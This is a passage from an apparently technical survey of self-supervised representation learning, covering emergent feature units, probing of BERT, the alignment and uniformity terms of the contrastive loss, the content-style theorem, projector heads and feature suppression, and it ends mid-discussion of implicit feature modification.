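| Shifted stripes | 68.7 | 95.3 |
| Rotated stripes | 52.3 | 77.8 |
| Video, shifts | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| Video, rotation in depth | 10.7 | 19.3 |

Part of this improvement comes from the network's design, which builds in tolerance to small shifts by applying the same weights at neighbouring positions and pooling the results. The largest relative gain was for rotation in depth, which the design does not specifically address, although such a rotation also shifts parts of the image. Goodfellow and colleagues also looked for units that responded to particular object categories but found no good ones. They suspected that the learning algorithms of the time could not produce such units from natural images alone.

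### Faces, cats and sentiment

Two years later, a much larger network did produce such units. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, trained an autoencoder with a billion weights on 10 million frames, each from a different YouTube video. The training penalised reconstruction error and encouraged sparse activity. The researchers tested every unit as a face detector on 37,000 images, of which 13,026 were faces.

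The best unit for detecting faces classified 81.7% of the images correctly. Always answering "no face" gives 64.8%, so the unit made about half as many errors. The best unit in the same network before training reached 67.0%, and the best of 100,000 simple templates cut from the training images reached 74.0%. Other units reached 74.8% for cat faces and 76.7% for human bodies, compared with about 68% for the best templates in both cases.

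These figures are slightly inflated because Le and colleagues chose the best unit and its threshold on the test images, though they chose the best template in the same way. The faces and the other images also came from different collections, so a unit could beat chance by detecting some other difference, such as framing. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because when the researchers removed frames with detectable faces from the training set and trained again, the best unit's accuracy fell to 72.5%, below that of the best template. The face unit therefore depended on faces in the training frames, though no labels marked which frames contained them.

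On ImageNet with about 22,000 categories, the network reached 13.6% accuracy when trained on labels from random weights, and 15.8% when label-free pretraining came first. The labels were the same in both cases, so pretraining gave the network something useful that it had not learned from labels alone.

For text, the best-known early example is a unit that tracks sentiment. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017) describes a recurrent network with 4,096 units, trained to predict the next byte of Amazon product reviews. The researchers then fitted a linear classifier to the network's activations, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, the classifier used surprisingly few units, and one of them predicted sentiment very well by itself. On film reviews, a threshold on this unit alone gave 92.3% accuracy,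 compared with 92.9% for all 4,096 units.

The researchers also showed that the network uses this unit. When they overwrote its value as the network generated text, the new value determined whether the review was positive or negative. The evidence for the face unit is weaker, since Le and colleagues measured only how well its activations matched the images. The training data probably helped the network learn the sentiment unit, because a reviewer's opinion affects which words come next on almost every line of a product review.

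None of these results shows that a network trained on labels would have lacked the same features. A face unit or a sentiment unit could also appear in a network trained to recognise faces or sentiment. Showing that labels cause a loss requires directly comparing networks trained with and without them.

### Several views of the same label

Pinchaud (2012), in *Unsupervised pre-training helps to conserve views from input distribution*, used information theory to compare training with and without labels. He observed that an image usually shows its label in several ways. For example, either half of a face may be enough to identify the person. He called any subset of a representation's components a view (unlike the altered copies called views in view-matching), and called a view complete if it determines the label by itself. He argued that training on labels keeps about as many views as are needed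 to predict the label, while label-free training keeps more because nothing in it favours one view over another. He expected the extra views to improve generalisation, much as averaging several separate predictors does, but did not test this.

To count views, he defined the information profile of a representation *B* with *m* binary units:

*f*(*n*) = average of *I*(*B*ᵢ; *Y* | *S*),

where the average runs over every unit *B*ᵢ and every set *S* of *n* other units. It gives the number of bits that one more unit adds about the label *Y* once *n* others are known. Adding up the first *n* values gives

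*F*(*n*) = *f*(0) + *f*(1) + … + *f*(*n* − 1),

which is the average information that *n* units carry about the label. Since *m* units can form *m*/*n* separate groups of size *n*, that ratio estimates how many non-overlapping views carry *F*(*n*) bits each. If 56 units out of 784 typically carried 0.9 bits, the representation would contain about 14 such views.

A rising profile means that units are informative only in combination, which is difficult for a linear probe, while a falling profile means that they carry the same information. In the XOR example, the profile rises because neither unit alone carries any information about the answer, so *f*(0) is 0, but the second unit determines the answer once the first is known, so *f*(1) is 1 bit.

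Pinchaud also proved that if the binary units together determine the class, and are independent of each other within each class, then a linear boundary separates each class from all the others.

For a given class, the proof sorts the units into those that are always 1, those that are always 0 and those that vary. Because the units are independent within the class, every combination of the varying ones can occur. Any two classes must therefore have at least one unit that is fixed at 1 in one class and at 0 in the other. Otherwise some pattern of activations could occur in both, and the units would not determine the class. Suppose the given class has *k* fixed units, and let an input's score be the number of these units that have the expected value minus the number that do not. Members of the class score exactly *k*, and members of any other class score at most *k* − 2. The score is a weighted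 sum of the units plus a constant, so a threshold at *k* − 1 is the required linear boundary.

The theorem does not apply to XOR because its units are not independent within a class. When *Y* is 0, *a* always equals *b*. Real representations rarely determine the class perfectly, but a linear rule is still optimal if the units are independent within each class, as the naive Bayes classifier assumes, because each unit then adds a separate term to the log odds.

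Pinchaud tested these ideas on MNIST, using small images of handwritten digits labeled odd or even. He gave most representations 784 units, one for each pixel. In the raw pixels, the profile peaked at about 40 units, so pixels were most informative in combination. Stacked Boltzmann machines trained without labels flattened the profile layer by layer and brought their units closer to independence within each class. They also kept many views, though fewer in each successive layer, while a Boltzmann machine trained on the labels seemed to keep only one.

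He also built a supervised encoder to hold several views, by rewarding every subset of a fixed size for predicting the label. It kept many views, but they were highly redundant. The contrast therefore depends partly on what the supervised objective rewards, and training on labels does not inevitably reduce a representation to one view.

The experiment is small, with one set of simple images, a one-bit label and information estimates from samples of subsets. The label is also a poor fit for the theorem, because a representation that keeps digit identity will tend to violate independence within a class. Units that respond to a 4 and units that respond to an 8 rarely fire together, even though both digits are even.

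Training on labels can leave more than one view in wide networks, but these views are copies of one another. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, studied convolutional networks whose last hidden layer was wider than they needed to fit the training data. The units in that layer tended to split into groups that carried the same information and differed only by independent noise. Sufficiently large random subsets of the units could fit the training set alone, so each was close to a complete view in Pinchaud's sense. This split occurred only in networks that used regularisation and made no errors on the training set. The results are consistent with a narrower version of Pinchaud's claim, that label-free training may keep more distinct evidence for a label than supervised training, which repeats the same evidence in wide networks.

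### The order of grammar and meaning in BERT

Language models can be tested for richer properties than whether a number is odd or even. BERT learned to fill in missing words without grammatical labels. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), Tenney, Das and Pavlick trained probes on BERT's frozen layers for eight linguistic tasks. For each task, they gave a series of probes access to more and more layers and recorded how much each added layer improved the score. They then averaged the layer numbers, weighted by those improvements, to find the depth at which the task typically became solvable.

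In the 24-layer version of BERT, parts of speech became readable between layers 3 and 4 on average, and coreference (whom a word such as "she" refers to) between layers 9 and 10. Grammatical relations and semantic roles (who did what to whom) fell in between. This order resembles the stages of older, hand-designed language software. It is based on averages over many sentences, and a property may be present in a layer where it is not yet readable.

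Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether BERT also encodes how a sentence's words fit together. Linguists draw this structure as a tree, in which the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. The probe learns a single matrix *B* for all sentences, chosen so that

‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖² ≈ the tree distance between words *i* and *j*,

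where *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ are the two words' representations. Connecting the words that the probe places closest together then reconstructs the tree. On the larger BERT, this recovered about 80% of the links that human annotators had drawn. A control whose contextual layer had random weights reached about 60%. Word identity and position therefore account for much of the score, but pretraining adds a substantial amount.

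In language models too, Odonnat and colleagues found that the final output was usually not the best place to read features from. A good default was the normalisation step just before the feedforward block, at 60% of the network's depth. Reading from there captured on average 86% of the improvement available from picking the best location for each task. This revises earlier work, which compared layers only by depth. They used classification tasks, so they did not test whether grammar still becomes readable before meaning in current models.

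### Supervised and label-free vision networks today

Doimo traced how the arrangement of images changes across the layers of ResNet152, a convolutional network trained on labels. The early layers removed groupings that did not help classification, until the images formed a single cloud at layer 34. Two clusters, animals and objects, appeared at layer 97, and clusters for individual classes emerged around layer 140.

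Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, compared supervised and label-free networks more directly. They grouped images by edge density, colour warmth and texture, then measured the share of each image's ten nearest neighbours in a layer that belonged to at least one of the same groups. In the early layers of all four networks they tested, this share was above 48%, compared with 15.2% expected from random placement. In later layers it fell markedly in the two supervised networks, a vision transformer (ViT) and ConvNeXt, but stayed high in the self-distillation model DINOv2 and in iGPT, which predicts images pixel by pixel.

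DINOv2's late layers also grouped images by what they depict, but iGPT's late layers did not. iGPT's neighbourhoods matched human descriptions best in its middle layers. Training without labels therefore does not guarantee that a network's final representation groups images by meaning.

They also measured how well the arrangement of images in one network predicts the arrangement in another:

Δ(*A* → *B*) ≈ (2/*N*) × the average rank in *B* of each image's nearest neighbour in *A*,

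where *N* is the number of images. A value near 0 means that neighbours in *A* are also neighbours in *B*, and a value near 1 means that the arrangements are unrelated. DINOv2's late layer predicted the supervised ViT's layers with values of 0.4 or lower, against about 0.6 in the other direction, so DINOv2 seemed to hold more information. Between DINOv2 and ConvNeXt, however, the values were about 0.5 both ways.

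Nearest neighbours cannot establish Mahaut and Baroni's conclusion that classifiers discard low-level information in their final layers, because neighbours depend on whichever properties dominate the distances between representations. A linear probe could still read colour perfectly after colour stopped dominating those distances. DINOv2 was also more than three times the size of either supervised network, and Mahaut and Baroni acknowledge that its larger layers leave room for more information.

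Odonnat and colleagues removed the difference in size by comparing networks with 307 million parameters each. The table shows the average accuracy of linear probes across 18 image datasets.

| Network | Final output | Best location for each dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised ViT | 66.0% | 70.4% |
| DINOv2 | 78.0% | 80.4% |
| DINOv3 | 79.8% | 81.5% |

Moving the probe to the best location helps the supervised network most, as we would expect if its last layers make some properties harder to read. But this closes only 2 points of its 12-point gap to DINOv2. The other 10 points remain even at the best location tested, so loss in the last layers can explain only a small part of the gap.

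The remaining difference may not be due to labels either, because the models were trained on different data. *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding* (Yu, Franzen and colleagues, 2026) lists ImageNet-21K, with about 14 million images, for the supervised ViT, 142 million images for DINOv2 and 1.7 billion for DINOv3. The gap between the supervised ViT and DINOv2 was less than 1 point on satellite images but almost 29 points on sketches, which are scarce in ImageNet. Broader training data could produce that pattern even if the training objectives were the same.

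Yu and colleagues' experiment is less exposed to this problem, because five of their eight label-free models were trained on ImageNet-1K, which has only about 1.2 million images. Yu and colleagues sorted each network's patch features into 27 clusters, coloured the images by cluster and compared the result with regions that people had labelled. The supervised ViT progressively lost fine detail in its deeper layers. A shortage of training images is probably not the cause, since it was trained on far more images than those five models. Intermediate layers usually gave the best match in label-free networks too, so late layers can lose useful structure even when training uses no labels.

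CLIP showed the same loss of detail, although it learns by matching images with their captions and never receives a class label. A caption, like a class label, describes an image in a few words and omits most of its detail. The loss may therefore depend more on how brief the training target is than on whether a person assigned it as a label.

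## Invariance: what the objective asks the network to discard

In view-matching, the training target for each view of an image is the network's own output for another view of the same image, so engineers influence what the network learns mainly by choosing how the two views differ. According to the usual account, which Scardecchia gives, cropping, recolouring and similar alterations make the learned representations invariant to "style" while keeping them informative about what the image shows.

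A representation *h* is invariant to an alteration *t* if *h*(*t*(*x*)) = *h*(*x*) for every input *x*. If a representation is invariant to recolouring, the network has discarded colour, but a low probe score alone cannot show that it has.

### The contrastive loss, term by term

SimCLR and related methods train a network on a matching problem. Given one view *y*, the task is to pick out its partner *x*, another view of the same image, from a line-up that also contains *M* other images *x*₁, …, *x*ₘ. The network *f* gives every view a vector of length 1, so the dot product of two vectors runs from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). The loss for one pair is

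−log [ exp(*f*(*x*)·*f*(*y*)/*τ*) / ( exp(*f*(*x*)·*f*(*y*)/*τ*) + Σᵢ exp(*f*(*x*ᵢ)·*f*(*y*)/*τ*) ) ],

where the temperature *τ* is a positive constant that sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, proved that as *M* grows, the average loss minus log *M* approaches the sum of two terms:

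alignment: −(1/*τ*) × the average of *f*(*x*)·*f*(*y*) over true pairs

spreading: the average over *x* of log [ the average of exp(*f*(*x*)·*f*(*x*′)/*τ*) over random images *x*′ ]

The alignment term is lowest when both views of every image get the same vector, and the spreading term is lowest when the vectors cover the sphere evenly. When Wang and Isola trained networks directly on simple measures of these two properties instead of the contrastive loss, the features did about as well or better on later tasks.

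The coloured shapes from earlier show how the two terms determine what a network keeps. Suppose an encoder puts the three shapes at equally spaced points on one circle and the ten colours at equally spaced points on another. With *τ* = 0.5, the limiting loss is as follows.

| What the encoder tracks | Alignment | Spreading | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (same vector for every input) | −2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
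| Colour, if each view gets a new random colour | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Shape | −2.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Shape and a little colour, if each view gets a new random colour | −1.80 | 0.84 | −0.96 |
| Shape and a little colour, if both views keep their colour | −2.00 | 0.84 | −1.16 |

When colour is redrawn at random for each view, an encoder that tracks only colour has a higher loss than one that tracks nothing. Adding a little colour to a shape encoder, so that colour accounts for a tenth of the vector's squared length, also raises the loss. The same addition lowers the loss if the views share their colour.

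This holds beyond the example, provided colour is independent of shape and makes a separate, additive contribution to the similarity of two vectors. That contribution lowers the alignment term by its average over true pairs. It raises the spreading term by the logarithm of its average exponential over random pairs, which is never smaller than its plain average over them. If each view gets a fresh colour, true pairs match in colour no more often than random pairs do, so the spreading term rises at least as much as the alignment term falls. The fall can exceed the rise if the views share their colour, because true pairs then always match and random pairs do not.

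A slight shift in hue is an intermediate case because the two views' colours remain correlated, so colour still helps to match them. This fits the results of Eastwood and colleagues, who found that colour stayed readable under weak alterations but not under strong ones.

### The content-style theorem

The problem of extracting what two measurements share predates deep learning. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, trace it to a statistical method that Hotelling introduced in 1936. They warn that flexible enough transformations can produce agreement between two measurements that share nothing real. Guaranteeing that the agreement reflects something shared therefore requires assumptions about how the data arose.

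von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, supply such a guarantee. They assume that a smooth, invertible process renders each image from a list of continuous factors, and that every combination of factor values is possible. Some factors, the content *c*, are exactly the same in both views. The rest, the style *s*, can change. Every style factor must have some chance of changing, alone or with others, and the change must be able to reach any value in some small range. Content may influence style, so the two need not be independent.

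Now take a smooth encoder *g* whose output has exactly as many numbers as there are content factors, each between 0 and 1, and suppose it minimises

the average of ‖*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x̃*)‖² − *H*(*g*(*x*)),

where *x̃* is the altered view and *H* is the entropy, which is highest when the outputs are spread evenly. The theorem states that *g*(*x*) is then an invertible function of *c*. In other words, the output contains all the content and nothing else.

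The proof first shows that an encoder can minimise both terms at once by ignoring style and spreading the content evenly over the available range. Any other minimiser must therefore do equally well on both terms. If its output depended on style, the two views would disagree with positive probability, and the first term would not be zero. If it merged different contents, its output could not be spread evenly. In simulations, encoders with too few output dimensions learned a mixture of the content, and those with too many used the extra dimensions for style.

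If content influences style, a probe can predict style even from features that encode only content. For example, it can guess yellow from the features of an encoder that ignores colour but recognises lemons. In simulations where content and style were independent, a nonlinear probe predicted content almost perfectly and style hardly at all (an *R*² of 0.07). When content influenced style, the style score rose to 0.80, although the content score barely changed.

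von Kügelgen and colleagues then trained SimCLR on rendered scenes containing one of seven kinds of object. In some runs they made the second view by altering the image, as engineers do in practice. In others they changed the factors inside the renderer, which matches the theorem much more closely. The table gives accuracy for object class and *R*² for the other factors.

| How the two views differ | Class | Object position | Spotlight position | Background hue |
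| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Renderer changes positions and hues | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Object class should count as content in every row, yet with small crops alone the encoder learned the background hue and did no better than chance on class. The next section covers such losses, which no alteration required. Combining the two alterations recovered class. The researchers conclude that the combination isolates class as the only content, but in their results the spotlight's position was still highly predictable, plausibly because cropping moves an object within the frame without changing the shading that reveals where the light comes from.

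Several of the theorem's assumptions fail on real images. Object class is discrete, while the theorem requires continuous factors. Cropping and rotation change several factors together, so style may not vary freely enough. Colour distortion can produce images that no combination of the original factors would produce. A crop can miss the object, so the two views don't share content. The theorem also describes the best possible encoder given unlimited data, and actual training may produce a different one. It is therefore best read as describing what the loss pushes the encoder toward, and only at the layer where the loss is computed.

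### Generating images from a representation

Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, tested whether pretrained features are invariant to the alterations used in pretraining. They trained a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from corrupted pictures and can then turn pure noise into a new picture, and gave it the original picture's representation as an extra input. They could then generate several pictures from one image's representation, each starting from different noise, and compare them. The representation kept whatever stays the same across these pictures and seems to have lost whatever varies.

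This works only if the encoder gives each generated picture the representation it was generated from. To check, the researchers fed each picture back through the encoder and ranked real images by how close their representations were to the picture's. The original image almost always came first, with an average rank of 1.00 for DINO and 1.16 for SimCLR.

Pictures generated from the backbone's output varied little, and even the pose and size of an animal stayed the same. When the researchers enlarged the original image, turned it grey or changed its colours, the generated pictures changed accordingly. The backbones therefore kept scale, colour and background, although training rewarded agreement between views that differed in crop and colour, but they appeared insensitive to vertical shifts.

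Pictures generated from the projector's output varied much more. They no longer showed whether the original was grey or the colour of its background, though they still seemed to reflect the object's scale. The contrast depended on the method. SimCLR's projector kept some information about the background, and for Barlow Twins, another view-matching method, the two outputs differed little except in sensitivity to colour.

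The researchers judged these pictures by eye, and variation in them can come from the generator rather than the representation. In one test, a generator trained on ordinary photographs reproduced colour-coded maps of street scenes poorly, but a second generator, trained on such maps, reproduced them faithfully from the same encoder's output. The finding that backbones keep details is more secure than the finding that projectors lose them, because a generator cannot consistently reproduce an arbitrary detail it never received.

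Probes also support the negative finding. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), which introduced SimCLR, describes nonlinear probes trained to predict which rotation had been applied to an image. Their accuracy was 67.6% on features from before the projector and 25.6% on features from after it, where guessing gives 25%. Bordes and colleagues ran linear probes for ImageNet classes on four encoders. Accuracy was higher on backbone features than on projector features for all four, by about 8 to 10 points (69.1% against 61.2% for one encoder).

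So the common belief is largely right about the projector's output and wrong about the backbone, which is the part that engineers keep.

### Why the projector absorbs the loss

The loss depends on the backbone only through the projector. If the projector ignores colour, the loss is the same whether or not the backbone encodes it, so training puts little pressure on the backbone to remove it. The projector then acts like Sevetlidis's readout, which ignores extra coordinates in the representation.

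Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) argue in *Guillotine Regularization* that discarding the projector helps because the layers nearest the loss specialise in the training task, and matching altered views is a different task from recognising objects. If this is right, making the training task more like the later task should shrink the backbone's advantage over the projector.

To test this prediction, SimCLR was trained on ImageNet with three kinds of matching pair. With the usual pairs, two altered views of the same image, the backbone's output did better than the projector's on later tasks. Pairing each image with its nearest neighbour according to another pretrained network reduced this advantage considerably on several tasks. When images were paired by class label, the projector's output did much better than the backbone's on ImageNet classification, and removing the projector was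 no longer necessary on several other tasks.

Labels add information as well as changing the task, so the comparison with class pairs alone can't establish the explanation. But the ranking of the two layers reversed, whereas extra information should improve both. A network trained with labels on 250 ImageNet classes also showed the effect. Its last layer was best for recognising those classes, while an earlier layer was best for classes the network had not seen.

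Under this explanation, the best layer can vary by task. For SimCLR, the backbone was best for ImageNet, but the projector's first layer was best for satellite images and for CLEVR, a set of rendered geometric scenes. Changing settings such as the temperature shifted the projector's accuracy considerably but barely affected the backbone's, so accuracy measured at the projector's output, where the loss is applied, is a poor guide to the quality of the backbone features that engineers keep.

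The backbone may lose a factor even when the pressure to remove it is weak. Testing whether the choice of alterations matters for the backbone requires experiments on tasks that need the discarded factors.

### When a discarded factor matters

Recognising plant species can depend on details such as the shade of a petal or the veins of a leaf. *Self-Supervised Learning of Plant Image Representations* (Moummad, Zaher and colleagues, 2026) trained SimCLR on 213,550 photographs of 4,271 species, then classified new photographs by their nearest neighbours in the learned representation.

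| Alterations, in addition to cropping and flipping | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 3.70% |
| Colour jitter, greyscale, blur, solarisation | 9.70% |
| Colour jitter, greyscale, blur | 9.96% |
| Colour jitter, posterisation, affine changes | 10.35% |
| The same, with greyscale | 9.83% |
| The same, with blur | 8.76% |

Colour jitter randomly shifts an image's colours, solarisation inverts its bright pixels, posterisation reduces the number of colour levels, and affine changes rotate, shift, scale or shear it. The second row is a standard set of alterations for general photographs. Replacing greyscale, blur and solarisation with posterisation and affine changes raised accuracy by 0.65 points. Adding blur to the new set lowered accuracy by 1.59 points, the largest loss from any single alteration, as we would expect if leaf texture matters.

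These differences are small, and the accuracies are low because the network is small. The gap between the first row and all the others is much larger. The best set still includes colour jitter, even though colour helps to identify plants. Removing every colour change would have been far worse than using the standard set.

Under a contrastive loss, a network can match two crops of one photograph by colour statistics alone, because the crops usually have similar colours. Bordes and colleagues reported this in 2021 after training a view-matching network with cropping only. A linear probe on it reached 95% accuracy on the training images but about 20% on new ones, and pictures generated from its representations matched the originals' colours but not their shapes. Altering the crops' colours makes colour a less reliable way to match them, so it can improve the features overall even if they lose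 some colour information.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters at scale. *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) argues, from experiments with DINOv2, that large-scale training doesn't need alterations tailored to photographs. But DINOv2 also learns to predict the features of masked patches, a training signal that SimCLR lacks.

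### Keeping the factor, or changing the pairs

Augmentation-aware training protects chosen factors by adding a second task, such as using the backbone representations of two views to predict how much their hue or crop position differs. The prediction can be accurate only if the backbone keeps information about colour and position, though the projector can still discard it. The method thus trains the backbone directly to keep information that it otherwise keeps only as a side effect of having a projector. Engineers must still choose in advance which factors to protect, and the method does nothing for a factor that the augmentations never change.

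Another approach pairs two different images of the same kind of object instead of two views of one image. Two photographs of different tow trucks usually differ in background, lighting and paint. By the argument about shared factors, those properties no longer help the network match the pair, while the parts that make something a tow truck still do.

Alkhalefi, Leontidis and Zhong (2025), in *The Impact of Semantic Pairs on Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, assembled 29,359 such pairs by hand from 187 ImageNet classes. For comparison, they trained the same methods on altered views of 29,359 single images from the same classes. With cropping as the only alteration, SimCLR reached 64.2% accuracy when trained on pairs of different images and 24.3% on views of the same image. The different photographs evidently supplied much of the variation that colour changes normally provide.

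The advantage of pairing different images was much smaller with the full set of alterations. On STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, SimCLR scored 85.6% with pairs of different images and 81.8% with altered views. VICReg, a view-matching method without a contrastive loss, improved by only 1.5 points with pairs of different images.

Part of this advantage may come from training on more photographs, because each pair of different images contains two photographs, while the baseline used altered views of one. The paper's tests with smaller training sets allow a rough correction for this. SimCLR scored 81.7% with 50 pairs per class, which contain up to 100 photographs, and 79.0% with altered views of 100 photographs per class. An advantage of 2.7 points remains when the number of photographs is about equal.

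The researchers picked the pairs from labelled classes and favoured classes that resembled those in the test sets, so the pairs were not label-free. *Guillotine Regularization* pairs nearest neighbours without using labels, but some neighbours will show different kinds of object, and the network that finds them has its own invariances.

Changing which images are paired also leaves the basic trade-off in place. A network trained on pairs of photographs of the same species learns to ignore lighting and background. If each pair instead shows two species of the same genus, the network learns to ignore the differences between species that a botanist needs to tell them apart.

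## Feature suppression: easy features that crowd out others

When von Kügelgen and colleagues created views using only small crops, SimCLR learned the background hue but predicted object class no better than chance. Cropping did not change the class, so the loss did not push the network to discard it. This is an example of feature suppression, in which a network fails to learn a feature that both views share and that could help match them, because an easier feature already satisfies the loss.

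Suppression and invariance have different causes and often need opposite remedies. A network becomes invariant to colour when the alterations make colour useless for matching, and milder alterations can restore its sensitivity to colour. A suppressed feature is still useful for matching, but it adds almost nothing once the network has learned an easier one. Getting the network to learn the suppressed feature often requires altering the easier one more strongly.

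### Three tests with competing features

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, built three datasets that let them control how strongly two features compete. Each image in the first dataset shows two handwritten digits on a canvas 112 pixels wide. One digit is always 20 pixels wide, and the other ranges from 20 to 80. Chen et al. trained a convolutional network with SimCLR, with random cropping as the only augmentation, and then trained linear probes to recognise single digits of each size. The table gives accuracy on the 20-pixel digit.

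| Width of the other digit | 20 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on labels | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | 98.7% | 87.5% | 24.9% | 20.3% |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | 97.8% | 96.5% | 88.5% | 39.9% |
| Untrained network | 16.5% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.5% |

SimCLR's accuracy on the other digit stayed above 97% throughout. Random crops often miss a 20-pixel digit, but they do so equally often in every column, so the crops alone can't explain the drop. The presence of several objects can't explain it alone either, because SimCLR still scored 98% or more with up to eight digits of equal size on the canvas.

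A score of 20.3% shows only that training made the small digit barely more readable from the representation than it is with random weights. The digit may still be present there.

For the second dataset, Chen and colleagues assigned a handwritten digit to each ImageNet photograph and pasted it at nine fixed places before cropping and recolouring. They varied the number of distinct digit drawings. With more drawings, probes on SimCLR's features classified the digit more accurately and the object in the photograph much less accurately. A network trained on the ImageNet labels was almost unaffected. With only a few drawings, many images in a batch share the same one, so SimCLR has to use the photographs to distinguish those images. With thousands of drawings, the digit alone is nearly enough to identify an image.

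The third dataset makes the easy feature as simple as possible. Besides red, green and blue, each image gets extra channels that each hold one random bit, repeated at every pixel. The alterations apply only to the colour channels, so both views of an image carry the same string of bits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make SimCLR ignore the picture completely. Chen and colleagues found that changing the contrastive loss or batch size, or adding a memory of past images, did not prevent this.

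### The arithmetic of a random tag

Suppose a batch contains 1,024 images, and the network must pick a view's partner from 1,024 candidates, one per image. This takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of information. Suppose also that both views of each image carry the same random 20-bit tag. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible tags, so the chance that any of the other 1,023 images has the same tag is about 1,023/1,048,576, or 0.1%. An encoder that uses only the tag can therefore identify the partner about 99.9% of the time.

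If *k* other images share the tag, an encoder using only the tag minimizes its loss by giving each of the *k* + 1 matching candidates the same probability, for a loss of log₂(*k* + 1) bits. Learning about the picture could reduce the average loss by at most the average of this amount.

| Length of the tag | Other images with the same tag, on average | Loss that the picture could still remove |
| --- | --- | --- |
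| No tag | 1,023 | 10 bits |
| 5 bits | 32 | 5.0 bits |
| 10 bits | 1.0 | 0.83 bits |
| 15 bits | 0.03 | 0.03 bits |
| 20 bits | 0.001 | 0.001 bits |

These figures describe an idealised matching task. In the real loss, the temperature limits how confident a match can be, so the loss never reaches zero. But the figures still show why a few bits can suppress other features so strongly, and why larger batches are a poor remedy. Each extra bit in the tag doubles the batch size needed to keep the same incentive to learn from the picture. Chen and colleagues calculate that 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion images.

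The same bits had little effect on a variational autoencoder, which learns to rebuild its input from a compressed and slightly noisy code. Rebuilding the bits perfectly does not reduce the error on the picture, so the model must still encode the picture to reduce that error.

Comparing each image with others may not be the only cause of suppression. In preliminary experiments, Chen and colleagues also saw it in BYOL, a view-matching method whose loss makes no such comparison. They also acknowledge that their datasets are artificial. In practice, engineers can scramble an easy feature, as they do with colour, only if they know about it.

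### Why a lower loss is not enough

In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) proved that a network can minimise the contrastive loss perfectly without learning every shared feature. Longer training and larger batches therefore do not guarantee that it will learn them all.

By their definition, an encoder suppresses a feature if its representations have the same distribution whatever value the feature takes, so the feature has zero mutual information with the representation. The encoder distinguishes the feature if different values never lead to the same representation. Suppression is a weaker condition than invariance. For example, an encoder that outputs only the exclusive-or of two independent random bits suppresses each bit, although flipping either one changes the output.

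The theorem assumes that the features are independent and that each is spread evenly over a sphere of the same dimension as the encoder's output. An encoder that outputs only the first feature gives both views of an image the same vector, so alignment is perfect. Its vectors also cover the sphere evenly, so spreading is perfect too, and the loss reaches its minimum. An encoder that outputs only the second feature reaches the same minimum, so the loss cannot determine which feature the network keeps.

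This is compatible with the content-style theorem, under which the best encoder keeps all the content. The theorem assumes an output only as large as the content needs, so the encoder can fill it only by using every factor. In the setting of Robinson and colleagues, a single feature fills the whole output. Suppression can therefore arise because the output is too small for all the shared features or, as with the random tag, because the matching task is too easy to require them all.

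Robinson and colleagues also tested whether encoders with a lower loss have better features in practice. They trained 33 encoders with different settings on Trifeature, a set of synthetic images that vary in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower loss tended to be better for predicting colour and worse for predicting shape and texture. Among seven encoders trained on photographs with pasted digits, those with a lower loss tended to be better for recognising digits and worse for recognising objects. The settings that varied included the temperature, which itself changes the loss, so these correlations don't show that longer training with fixed settings would make shape harder to predict from the features.

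Making the matching task harder changes which features the network learns. One way to do this is to lower the temperature, which gives more weight to the candidates that look most like the partner. Another is to sample such candidates more often. On Trifeature, both methods made the network represent shape and texture better but colour worse. Robinson and colleagues explain this trade-off with a second theorem. If every candidate in the line-up has the same value of some feature, any encoder that minimises the loss suppresses that feature. For an encoder that relies on colour, the hard candidates are those with similar colours, so colour no longer helps to tell them apart.

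### Two remedies, and how they compare

Robinson and colleagues proposed implicit feature modification to avoid this trade-off. During training, the method subtracts a small amount *ε* from the similarity between a view and its partner, and adds *ε* to the similarity between the view and every other image. This is equivalent to moving the vectors in the directions that make the match hardest, which weakens the features the encoder currently uses. The method averages the loss from this harder task with the ordinary loss, so that training still rewards the original features.

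On Trifeature, the method improved the readout of colour, shape and texture at all three temperatures tested. Gains were smaller on more realistic images. Accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes rose from 80.4% to 81.1%, and on a set of lung scans, the *r*² for predicting a standard measure of lung function rose from 0.566 to 0.615.

The algebra suggests that this remedy should do little if an easy feature already identifies every image. Lowering the partner's similarity by *ε* and raising every other image's by *ε* multiplies the weight of each other image, relative to the partner, by exp(2*ε*/*τ*), where *τ* is the temperature. With *ε* and *τ* both at 0.1, each other image counts as if it appeared about 7.4 times among the candidates. But these copies add no new candidate that shares the partner's easy feature.

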